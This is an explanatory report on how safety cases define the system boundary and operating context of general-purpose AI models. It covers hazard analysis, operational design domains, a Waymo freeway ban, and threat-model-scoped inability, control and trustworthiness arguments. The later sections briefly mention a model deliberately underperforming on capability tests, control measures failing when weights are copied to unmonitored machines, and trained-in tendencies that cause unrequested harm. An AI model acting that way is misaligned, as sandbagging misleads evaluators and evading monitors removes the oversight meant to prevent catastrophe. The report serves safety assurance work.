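# Defining the system boundary and operating context of general-purpose AI models in safety arguments

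## What a safety argument must define first

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their spread into carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator relies on it when deciding whether the system may go into service.

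Since 2024, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, have adopted the method for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many different systems. The method fits these models awkwardly because safety engineers expect to know what a system is and where it will work before anyone claims it is safe, whereas developers release general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed. People in the field disagree about whether a safety claim about such a model is possible and, if it is, what the claim would be about.

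### The form of the claim

Feakins and colleagues quote a definition from the older safety literature, under which a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers treat the operating environment as essential because harm depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate as an example of a hazard. The wrong rate may waste some saline in one ward but kill a patient on morphine in another. Engineers need to know which ward the pump is in before they can judge how bad the fault is or how much effort to put into preventing it.

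Several words have narrower meanings in safety arguments than in ordinary speech. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the vocabulary volume of the 15026 series of international standards on assurance, defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour that the individual parts do not. A complete system includes the equipment, software, staff and documents it needs to run. The system boundary separates what a safety case sets out to show from what it takes as given, and where to draw it is partly a choice. If the boundary includes the nurse who sets a hospital pump, the safety case has to show that nurses set it correctly. If the nurse is outside the boundary, the argument assumes that they do, and somebody at the hospital has to make that assumption true.

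The environment is everything outside the boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it. The operating context is broader and covers the system's uses, users, surroundings, connected systems and oversight. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its environment, so the wrong dosage rate is a hazard even on the ward where it only wastes saline. Definitions of "hazard" vary. ISO/IEC/IEEE call such a state a "dangerous condition", and Feakins and colleagues define a hazard more loosely, as a potential source of harm.

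### The order of work

Safety engineers define the system and its context before they look for hazards. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it, such as a sticking valve in the pump. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a component's failure and works up to its effect on the whole system. Neither is enough for automated machines, which can do harm even when every part works. McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers, especially in the car industry, have come to examine whether a system is safe when it does exactly what its designers intended.

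The next step is to decide how much risk to accept. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. The working rule in Britain is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for a risk keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Engineers derive safety requirements from the gap between the current risk and the tolerable risk. For the pump, these might be a second valve, an alarm, or more rigorous checking of the software. The safety case then argues, with evidence, that the finished system meets those requirements.

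Every later stage depends on the first. An analyst who does not know the ward will miss hazards, have no basis for setting a tolerable level of risk, and derive requirements that do not fit the actual hospital. The work also has to be redone when the facts change. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the volume on assurance cases in the same series (15026-2), calls for maintaining the case whenever the system's design, operational environment or use changes, because any of these can undermine the context and assumptions behind the argument.

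### What the standard asks of a top-level claim

An assurance case is the same kind of document as a safety case, but it can cover any property of a system, such as security or reliability. 15026-2 uses the vocabulary volume's definition of a claim, which is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "The pump is safe" lacks almost all of these elements. A complete claim would be "Until its next service, on adult wards with trained nurses, the pump has less than a one in 10,000 chance of delivering a dose more than 5 per cent off the set rate." A test or a hospital's records could show this claim to be false.

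The 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard lets a case's authors, or the authority that approves the system, choose the top-level claim, and it sets no requirements on the quality of the document's contents. A case with a carelessly chosen context can therefore conform. The first edition, preserved in IEEE's *Adoption of ISO/IEC 15026-2:2011* (2011), had two rules that are useful for judging arguments about AI. It required authors to justify their choice of top-level claim, and it required the supporting material, taken together, to cover all the conditions for which the claim applied. Under the second rule, support must cover everything the claim covers, whether that is one ward or every possible use.

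### One robot in two buildings

McDermid and colleagues use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply on contact and take particular care that its control software is sound. In a factory, the robot is more likely to endanger the workers who maintain it. The most important control there may well be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance and switch it back on from a safe distance.

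Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a notation for safety cases in which arguments support claims and evidence supports the arguments. A fragment of a case for the care home might run as follows:

- Claim: The robot is acceptably safe for helping residents out of their chairs in this home, with trained care staff on duty.
- Context: The robot's model and software version, the rooms, the residents' state of health, the duties of staff, and the level of risk that is tolerable.
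- Argument: The analysis has found the hazards that this robot presents in this home, and the robot meets the requirements derived from each.
- Sub-claim: When the robot touches a person, its force stays below a level that frail adults can bear.
- Evidence: Measurements of contact force during the sudden movements that such residents make.

Some of the context is outside the line marked "context". The top-level claim names the home and the staff, the argument is about hazards in this home, and the evidence comes from tests with a certain kind of person in mind. In 15026-2, the context is a list of definitions, shared assumptions and references to documents about the system, and each item of evidence also has its own scope of applicability.

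If the owner now moves the robot to a factory, the force measurements are just as accurate, and the sub-claim about force may still be true. But the argument fails, because its list of hazards was made for another building and doesn't include a fitter reaching inside the machine. Somebody has to redo the hazard analysis, and the new case must add a sub-claim about disabling autonomy.

### Taking freeways out

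Engineers of self-driving vehicles record part of the operating context as an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated function is designed to work properly. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the car industry's standard definition, from the engineering body SAE International, which mentions limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. An ODD is narrower than an operating context because it mostly leaves out who supervises the vehicle and what the vehicle is for.

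California applies this idea in its licensing of autonomous vehicles. Under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 regulations, a company needs an approved permit to deploy one on public roads, and there is a separate application for changing the permit's operational parameters. Applicants must submit a structured safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Up to 400,000 test miles from other jurisdictions can count towards original deployment, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, but only if the company drove them in an operational design domain (ODD) comparable to California's.

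In November 2026 the department used these powers on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo had offered the public freeway rides since November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the rides resumed in late July. On November 5 three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On November 11 the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. The department's spokesperson told KQED that the repeated incursions made driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

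The department restricted freeway rides but let rides on city streets continue. The cars and their software were the same on both kinds of road, so the distinction makes sense only if safety is a property of a system in a particular setting. Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, from Los Angeles to Miami, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which also changes the context because a person is there to take over.

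Waymo says its cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers across all its driverless miles. But cars can have an excellent average and still handle one uncommon situation badly, and the department was concerned with such a situation. Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In terms of the order of work, the department named a hazard and asked for evidence that Waymo meets the requirement that follows from it.

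The episode also shows that some ODD limits are hard to enforce. The cars had trouble on freeways with construction closures, which can appear or disappear overnight. A temperature limit is easy to enforce because a simple sensor can detect when the machine has left its range. A limit such as "no active work zones" is enforceable only if the car can recognise a work zone, which these cars had repeatedly failed to do. Excluding every freeway was cruder but could be enforced from a map. Ryan and McDermid add that a domain written by people may not match the conditions that a machine-learning component can handle. Their example is an image-recognition program that labelled street art on a building as a bus, in a scene that would not trouble a human driver.

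### One model, many systems

A robotaxi has a short list of uses, and largely the same company makes it, operates it and writes its safety case. General-purpose AI models have many uses, and these roles may be split among several companies. The model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and safeguards through which people use it. A deployment is the use of one such system by particular users for a particular purpose. Legislators have their own definitions of "model" and "AI system", which don't all draw the same boundaries.

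The same language model might answer questions in a public chat app and edit files on a company's servers. McDermid and colleagues mention models that a developer further trains to calculate voyage plans for autonomous ships. These systems have very different hazards. A model could plot a ship's course across a reef or delete a company's customer database, depending on what somebody has connected it to. Other hazards, such as an ability to help with making a weapon, are present wherever the model is used. McDermid and colleagues call work on these general abilities "upstream" safety and the older practice of assessing a product in its setting "downstream" safety.

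The developer of a general-purpose model therefore gets stuck at the first step. It knows the model but not most of the systems that other companies will build with it, and users can adapt the model after release. The companies that do know the settings usually cannot see how the developer built and trained the model, yet McDermid and colleagues stress that downstream analysis needs a view of the design. If the developer writes "for any use" in the top-level claim, the 2011 rule on coverage requires support that nobody could collect. If it leaves the use out, the statement lacks its conditions and is no longer a claim in the standard's sense. Feakins and colleagues also note that industries with mature safety practice derive many of their requirements from established standards, and frontier AI has no comparable set.

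People working on the problem have given five main answers. Some safety engineers hold that nobody can call a model safe without defining its context, and one of them, Heidy Khlaaf, has proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) from cars to AI in general. A second approach is to scope the argument by threat model, so that the developer argues about one harm at a time. A threat model describes a harm, who or what could cause it, and the steps that would lead to it. A third group treats the developer's internal use of a model, often before any release, as an operating context that needs its own argument. Others would write a separate argument for each deployment, based on its actual users, tools and oversight. The fifth approach is to treat the model as a component. The developer states conditions of use, and each integrator, meaning an organisation that builds the model into its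 own product or work, must show that its system meets them.

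## The view that a model without a context cannot be called safe

Some engineers hold that nobody can call a model safe without defining its context. They rely on a principle from the study of aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft, which Leveson (2011) explains most fully in *Engineering a Safer World*. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so nobody can establish it by examining one part.

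### Safety and reliability

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning one that exists only at the level of the whole system. An inspector cannot tell whether a plant is acceptably safe by studying one valve, and Leveson regards statements about the "safety of the valve" as meaningless unless they specify where the valve is and what it does there. Similarly, firing a gun may be safe in an empty desert but is plainly unsafe in a crowded shopping mall, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

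Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure it for a valve on a test bench. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. When most accidents began with a broken part, engineers could use reliability as a rough substitute for safety. Leveson argues that this no longer works for complex machines that depend on software.

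Her main example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the craft came down, its landing legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal, which was normal for legs of that design. The onboard software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the descent engines too early, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not worked out how the two would interact.

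A system can also be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but airlines can update them with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden weather changes. A bad forecast may cost money without putting the aircraft in danger.

Developers of AI models publish a lot of test-bench evidence, such as scores on sets of standard questions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, class these scores as facts about a component, even when the test has "safety" or "alignment" in its name. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient to establish safety. They also reject the possible objection that testing a large model comes close to testing the whole AI system because the model does nearly all the work. They answer that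 such a model only packs a vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions into one component.

They also describe what can happen when a company reuses evidence from one setting in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

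### An operating envelope for AI

Heidy Khlaaf applies this way of thinking to general-purpose models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper she wrote for the security company Trail of Bits. She begins by separating safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. She treats alignment as a system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do even while it meets its requirements.

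Her example is a self-driving car that is required to get into the right lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause crashes. By the same reasoning, a model that always does what its users want has met a requirement, but this does not show that it is safe.

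Khlaaf's central claim is that general-purpose models have no defined operating envelope, meaning the range of conditions in which they should behave properly. Without one, she argues, evaluating their risk and safety becomes "intractable", because there are too many applications and each brings its own risks. This is a weaker claim than Leveson's that the question is meaningless, since an intractable question still has an answer, even if nobody can work it out in practice. If Khlaaf is right, a developer can make progress by considering fewer uses.

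Khlaaf compares AI assessment to aircraft certification. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard method for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She concludes that AI assessors should not start by trying to evaluate general models for all conceivable tasks. The comparison also shows that a context can be broad. Airlines fly one approved design on thousands of routes, and the authority does not need a list of them because the approval comes with operating limits.

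Khlaaf therefore proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems in general, with five categories:

- **Application or domain.** This is the field in which people use the system, such as health, law or finance. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model.
- **Users and agents.** These include end users, the people whom the model makes predictions about, the owners of the data, and the workers who label it. For humans who oversee or correct the system, Khlaaf lists nine possible roles, one of which is "warm body".
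- **Vector.** This is the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the source code or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics.** Examples are age, disability, race and migration status.
- **Assets.** These are things the organisation could lose, including data, computing power, money and staff.

The list covers more than a car's operational design domain does. It includes the people around the system, which makes it closer to a full operating context.

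An assessor using the method goes through every category and asks what hazards could arise, alone or in combination. Each hazard gets a row in a table. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns software that classifies pictures of skin as cancerous or not:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design, during model training |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups of people |
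| Trigger | Somebody uses the classifier on a patient who is not white |
| Application | Human health |
| Users | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Potential effect | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer or label it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

The risk index comes from a system safety standard of the US Department of Defense. Its number gives severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (the least serious), and its letter gives frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). B means "probable", and 2 means "critical", which in Khlaaf's adapted scale includes discrimination that may lead to physical harm and serious errors affecting many people. Khlaaf leaves the columns for mitigation and for the index after mitigation empty. A developer might fill them by collecting more pictures of darker skin and scoring the hazard again.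 The assessor repeats this until no undesirable risk remains.

If a general-purpose model has the same gap in its training pictures and nobody has said what the model is for, the assessor can still fill in the first two entries. But the trigger, the effect and the risk index all depend on the application. In a program that sorts holiday photographs, the same gap might only put some pictures in the wrong album. The row supports Khlaaf's case well, and also shows that an assessor can discover something important about a model before knowing its use.

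Defining the context still doesn't supply the probabilities. Khlaaf gives no data behind the "B" and calls estimating such probabilities an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. In another example, her band for an "occasional" hazard runs from one in 1,000 to one in 10. The skin classifier also has only one use, whereas a general-purpose model would need a table for each use, an approach that others have developed into separate safety cases for each application. Several of the five categories also do not set limits. An operator can use "dry roads only" to decide when to stop the car, but "race" in the table only reminds the assessor to look for a certain kind of harm.

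### Why Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron

Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, wrote his 2025 paper in response to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The report defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. Dobbe objects that this draws the boundary around the technology and leaves out the people who use it. The definition therefore excludes some of the most useful remedies, such as staff training, rules for working with the tool, and bans on particular uses.

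Dobbe argues that engineers have to set safety goals for the whole system and then work down to what the model must do. A developer who starts with the model has no such goals to work from. Without a context, he writes, "we cannot make any claims on safety", and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

He adds an argument about complexity from Leveson, which he had already applied to language models in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022). Leveson calls the problem the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so programmers can keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, it is usually quicker to add another layer of code than to redesign the system. The only remaining limit is how much people can understand. Leveson thinks the worst trouble comes when no one is clear about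 what the software should do or what it must avoid.

Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. Developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and they expect other companies to build products on those models. This puts more distance between the people who made the software and those who understand the hospital or power station where it will run. He suggests that for many safety-critical uses the logical choice may be to avoid general-purpose AI and build something simpler.

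The arguments about context and complexity support different conclusions. If statements about safety mean nothing without a context, "this model is unsafe" means as little as "this model is safe". Yet Dobbe asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers "In some ways, yes." Only the argument about complexity can support that answer, and it still applies after someone defines the context. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model for one carefully described task still depends on a component that nobody fully understands. Dobbe's advice against such models in safety-critical work therefore depends on how well engineers can contain a part they don't understand, and his example of weather forecasts shows that they sometimes can.

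In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), Rob Alexander, a safety engineer at the University of York, draws more gradual distinctions between uses. He sees little need for oversight when people use generative AI in place of clip art. For decisions about credit or housing, or for summaries of medical investigations, he wants organisations to build a wider system around the tool to catch its errors. He thinks that letting it control medical treatment or steer a car could be "extremely dangerous", because engineers have almost none of the guarantees they rely on for other safety-critical software. He does not rule these uses out permanently, but asks for long preparation first, with laboratory research and new industry standards.

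### Misuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by considering deliberate misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningful only when a context is specified. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The text of such an email may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the criminal does not have to show the model, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

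Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons and disinformation. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

Leveson's argument rests on parts interacting in ways their designers did not foresee, while Narayanan and Kapoor's rests on an attacker always being able to keep the context from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour monitoring by the company that hosts a model, because the company can look at hundreds of requests from one account while the model has to judge a single request.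 They would still have experts attack models before release, a practice called red teaming, but as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They see no point in testing whether somebody can misuse the model, because they think somebody always can.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than the title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the subject consented, they used such images as an example of their rule instead.

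Two of their premises depend on the state of the technology. Their example about biological weapons assumes that models add little to what is already on the internet, which could change as models improve. Their phishing example assumes that the model receives only one request. Many models now work as agents that open files and web pages and carry out tasks over many steps, so they may have much more information about what a user is doing. An attacker can respond by splitting the work among several accounts or models, so the argument still holds, but it is weaker than it was for a chatbot.

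### What the argument rules out

The principle that harm depends on surroundings still allows some claims about a model alone. Leveson accepts that engineers can state the reliability of a part in isolation. Kroll and colleagues regard component tests as necessary, and Dobbe agrees that a developer can analyse a model's reliability. None of them would stop a developer from reporting that a model answers 95 per cent of a given set of medical questions correctly, but they object to concluding from that result that the model is safe.

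The principle also does not show that every hazard changes with the context. A valve with sharp edges can cut whoever handles it, in any plant. Engineers pay little attention to the edges because a cut finger is trivial beside a release of toxic gas, and the risk of a release depends on the whole plant. With general-purpose models, the gravest hazard may be one that persists across contexts. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon might do so in a chat app, in an office program or on the novice's own computer. A developer who showed that the model lacked this ability would have ruled out one route to harm in many contexts at once, which is the idea behind scoping an argument by threat model. The claim would still rest on assumptions about the user and the tools connected to the model, and it would not cover unrelated hazards, such as errors about skin cancer.

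In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are close on where to put safety measures, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse certain requests is worthwhile. Neither side's advice settles what a developer may claim about a model on its own.

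Some readers of the essay raised a harder case, in which tendencies acquired in training lead a model to do harm that no user asked for. The model would carry those tendencies into every product that contained it. The damage would depend on what the model could access, but a developer would have to study the model itself to find the tendencies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about attackers who withhold context does not apply to this case, because there is no attacker.

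Researchers have also argued online about a blunter version of the position, that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without a stated use and a standard to check it against. Critics replied that a metal rod in a car is just as safe whether or not a standard for rods exists. Others pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is dangerous without a standard for bears, and that nobody would need a specification to condemn a system that killed almost all life on Earth. One critic added that testers' failed attempts to make GPT-4 do dangerous things were some evidence about the model.

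The defender of the blunt version then narrowed it, arguing that anyone who calls a system safe in some respect must be able to say what would make it unsafe in that respect. This is a rule about what people may claim, and it fits the critics' examples. A model may be safe for a given use before anyone is in a position to say so. The rule also allows limited claims, as long as the developer names the harm.

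### Steel and operating systems

One objection is that the argument would also apply to steel and operating systems, which are sold for uses that their makers cannot list. By the same reasoning, steel could not be called safe, yet nobody concludes that mills should stop selling it.

Safety engineers can accept the comparison. A mill sells steel of a certain grade and stated strength without calling it safe, and the engineer who designs the bridge has to show that the bridge will stand. An operating system that is fine on an office computer may be unsuitable for a life-support machine. The objection does show that even if nobody can call a model safe, it doesn't follow that nobody should use it. Dobbe's advice against using general-purpose models in safety-critical work also depends on his argument about complexity.

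A difference between steel and language models supports Dobbe's argument. A builder can learn almost everything that matters about steel from a few numbers, such as the load a rod will bear at a given temperature, and those numbers hold in a car as well as in a bridge. Nobody has such a short list for a language model, whose behaviour can change with the wording of a request or the software around it. A company that builds a product on a model therefore has much less information about the model than a bridge designer has about steel.

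Household appliances are a more awkward comparison for the safety engineers. Manufacturers sell kettles as safe for ordinary domestic use without seeing the kitchens. They can because "ordinary domestic use" is a context, although a very broad one, and they know roughly what people do with kettles. A developer might try to make the same claim about a chat assistant and its ordinary users. Leveson, Khlaaf and Dobbe all insist on a context, but none gives a rule for how narrow it has to be. One of Khlaaf's sample applications is "human health", which could cover both a fitness app and a program that triages emergency patients.

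## Scoping the argument by threat model

Most developers of the most capable models, along with researchers around the UK AI Security Institute, start from a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and list the routes by which a model could help cause it. They then argue that, wherever people use the model, it does not supply something each route needs, or that safeguards stop it from doing so. This lets them avoid the question of how narrow a context has to be.

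### Fixing the harm instead of the setting

An argument based on a threat model covers one harm in every setting. The safety case for the care-home robot is based on context instead, so it has to cover every hazard the robot could cause in that home, including crushed fingers, falls and fires.

Both kinds of argument can fail because they omit a hazard or a route to catastrophe. Engineers can look for hazards in a care home by walking round the building, talking to staff and reading the accident book, but a developer looking for routes to catastrophe has no such place to inspect. Most of the routes are hypothetical, and the people most motivated to find new ones don't disclose them.

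Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. The list contains every route to the harm that the model could realistically open.
2. Every route on the list has a step that the attacker cannot take without help and cannot get round.
3. The model does not supply that step in any setting, because it lacks the ability or because safeguards hold.

A safety argument scoped by threat model claims that its list of threat models is complete, that each one includes a step the attacker must complete, and that the model cannot supply that step. If all three claims are true, releasing the model does not make the harm appreciably more likely. The developer's tests mostly concern the third claim. The first two are about attackers and the world, and testing the model cannot establish them.

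The mathematics of attack chains shows why it is hard to prove that a capability is necessary for an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so the probability of the attack is the product of the probabilities of its phases. If one phase is impossible, so is the attack. But attackers can complete some phases in more than one way. An attacker can get into a network by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw, and the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the chances of success by phishing and by software flaw. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, the attacker gets in 44 per cent of the time, and closing off the software flaws only reduces this to 30 per cent. So showing that a model cannot find software flaws does not show that it cannot help people break into networks.

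A model can also raise the risk without supplying a missing step. If it makes each phase of a four-phase attack one and a half times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes about five times as likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a route as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. A model that only made attacks cheaper to launch would increase the number of attempts, and so the expected harm, even if no attempt became more likely to succeed.

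### Four reasons why a harm might not happen

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework on which the institute's researchers later built. The framework addresses catastrophes, meaning large-scale devastation such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, other software and staff, and the setting in which they will operate. It then turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes that must not happen, such as someone using the models to develop a weapon of mass destruction, or copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from the company's servers.

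Next, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as the assumption that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service. It then divides the system into parts and argues that no part could cause any of the outcomes on its own. Finally, it considers what the parts could do in combination.

Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument with a story about a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, or because the head of a security firm vouches for it. The corresponding arguments about AI are:

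- **Inability:** the AI systems could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** they could cause it, but measures such as monitoring prevent them.
- **Trustworthiness:** they could cause it, but they reliably behave as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the systems to be safe.

Of these arguments, only inability comes close to holding in every operating context. Clymer and colleagues intend it to cover a model that runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or that anyone can download. A control argument stops applying if a thief copies the weights to a computer without the monitoring it relies on. A trustworthiness argument depends on the model being used in conditions similar to those in which its developer tested it. The operating context therefore matters more as models become more capable and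 developers can no longer rely on inability.

Even an inability argument has a time limit. Clymer and colleagues define a deployment window as the period in which the systems operate in their setting, and the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during that window is below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. Extending the window requires a new assessment, partly because a model's effective abilities can grow after release as people retrain it or write better scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it act in steps).

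To make an inability argument, a red team of experts first identifies strategies that people, or the AI systems themselves, could use to cause the outcome if nothing restricted the systems. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe substitutes for the dangerous activity. For a biological weapon, the task might be to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions on weapons development. The developer also trains the model on examples of the tasks done well, to help reveal any hidden ability. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not carry out the strategies.

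Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some strategies. They require only that a team be good enough at finding strategies compared with the people and AI systems that might pursue them. They also recommend a margin of safety, because a clever scaffold or an overlooked strategy is less likely to make a model dangerous if the model fails much easier versions of the tasks. They consider evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities strong but expect it to become unavailable, because a model that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of those abilities.

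### How broad the scope can be

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, treat scope as one of four parts of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and how people will get access to it, says which later changes the case already covers, and states any time limit or excluded use. For them, operational context mainly means who can use the model and how, and it need not specify what the model is used for. In their sample case, anybody with a free online account can use the model for anything the company's policy allows. That description would lack most of what Khlaaf needs, because she wants a risk assessment for each application.

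The sample case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolds. Once people have used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The allowance partly serves as an operating limit, but it limits what people do to the model instead of where they use it.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad scope makes assurance difficult, because nobody can assess every possible scenario individually. They suggest that developers may have to make safety cases for specific applications instead of general release, though better methods might make this unnecessary. They prefer a broad scope where developers can support it, because companies can then sell the system for more purposes and society benefits more. They also expect other kinds of argument to replace inability arguments as models improve. Their disagreement with the engineers who insist on a context is partly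 about timing. Both sides accept that a claim covering all uses can become unsupportable, but Buhl and colleagues thought that in 2024 developers could still reasonably make such a claim about catastrophic harm.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked the idea out in most detail. They are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, and they used Claims-Arguments-Evidence to show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. One branch of their template runs from a general claim to a test result:

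1. The AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional cyberattacks.
3. It cannot help a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
4. It does not reach the apprentice's level on two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
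5. In a particular test set-up, such as an automated agent with some human oversight, its scores fall below that level.

Goemans and colleagues call the claim about the non-expert a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. A full case would contain many of them. The exercises are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They are easy to mark because the player either finds the string or does not. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do without the model, but Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers in an experiment may not share real attackers' motives or constraints.

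Each step that replaces a broader claim with a narrower one needs a side-claim that the narrower claim is an adequate replacement. These side-claims include that the risk models are the right ones, that failure at the puzzles predicts failure in real attacks, and that the testers got the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues propose evidence for these, including reviews by outside experts, but leave some others as assumptions. One is that testers can underestimate a model only if they don't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperforms.

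To avoid testing every attack, the developer can start with the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the model cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder attacks either. This makes an endless list of attacks manageable, but it assumes that tasks that are difficult for people are also difficult for a model. A model might fail a puzzle that an apprentice could solve, yet be able to check millions of lines of code for one known type of mistake, which no human team would attempt. Goemans and colleagues call for more work on how AI could make attacks larger or more frequent, which their template does not capture.

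Safety arguments also record defeaters, the specific doubts that would undermine a claim if left unanswered. For example, governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a list drawn from public sources may have gaps. Cooperation with national security agencies could help fill them. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also choose exercises that the model does badly on, which would understate the risk.

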